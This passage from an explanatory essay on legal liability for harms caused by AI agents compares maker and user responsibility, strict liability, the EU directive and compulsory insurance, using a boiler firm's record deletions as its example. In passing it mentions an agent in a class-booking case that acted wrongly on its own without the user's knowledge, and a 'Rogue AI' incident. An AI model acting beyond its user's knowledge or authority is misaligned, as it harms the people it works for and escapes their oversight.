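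Suppose 1,000 firms use the same product as the boiler firm, and each has a 1% chance per year of a mistaken deletion that costs $20,000. Their combined expected loss is $200,000 a year. If the designer could halve that loss by spending $50,000 once to show the rule on the screen, the savings would cover the cost in six months. But each firm would save only $100 a year, so no single firm would pay for the change. In theory, they could all pay a little more for a safer product, but only if they knew the screen was leaving something out. Liability for the losses would give the designer a reason to make the change without waiting for customers to ask.

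Makers can also see patterns across thousands of users, and they can insure themselves and include the cost in their prices. Users often can't supervise agents closely. Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, told a Senate hearing that agents' speed and volume often make detailed human supervision impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

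The argument for holding users liable starts with deliberate misuse. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, compares the Hawley–Murphy bill to holding a carmaker liable because robbers used its car to get away. It also raises the concern that heavy penalties would slow American companies in their competition with China. The carmaker comparison fits a user who tells an agent to hack a bank, but not the class-booking example, in which the agent did wrong on its own, without the user's knowledge.

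A better reason to hold the customer responsible, which also applies to coding agents, is that the customer knows and controls things the maker does not. If the maker had to pay for every bad deletion, the boiler firm would have less reason to limit who can delete records or to keep a backup. Users should also be held responsible when they can easily check a result, which is why Rule 11 works tolerably well in principle for lawyers, who can look up a citation in minutes.

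The Business Times raises a different objection, this one to strict liability, which makes certain parties pay regardless of fault. A company that tested its agent thoroughly would have the same exposure as one that released something half-finished, so the incentive to test would disappear. But the two companies' exposure is the same only after an accident has happened, and testing makes accidents less likely. If an accident costs $100,000 and testing cuts its yearly probability from 2% to 1%, the careful company saves an expected $1,000 a year. Strict liability is more likely to weaken the incentive to be careful for whoever no longer has to pay. The EU directive partly avoids this by reducing compensation for injured people who were themselves at fault.

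These arguments support dividing liability by what each party could have known and changed. In the boiler case, the designer would be liable for hiding the rule, and the firm for letting one employee delete thousands of records without a backup. Relative fault, as in Colorado's law, suits this division, but working out the shares takes time and expert evidence, and an injured customer should not have to wait for that. The EU's approach lets him recover in full from the manufacturer, which can then pursue the firm. This is better for him if his kind of loss is covered and the manufacturer can pay.

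A manufacturer might not be able to pay if one faulty update caused thousands of accidents. The experts in Keith's report discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 US law under which nuclear plant operators carry private insurance and share the cost of a large accident. This would protect victims of a catastrophe better than the right to sue a bankrupt company. Insurers could charge more for agents that delete things without showing why, but they would need far better accident data to set those prices. The poisoned customer's claim is small enough for ordinary insurance. The boiler firm's insurer could pay him promptly, then argue with the designer's insurer about the missing line on the screen.
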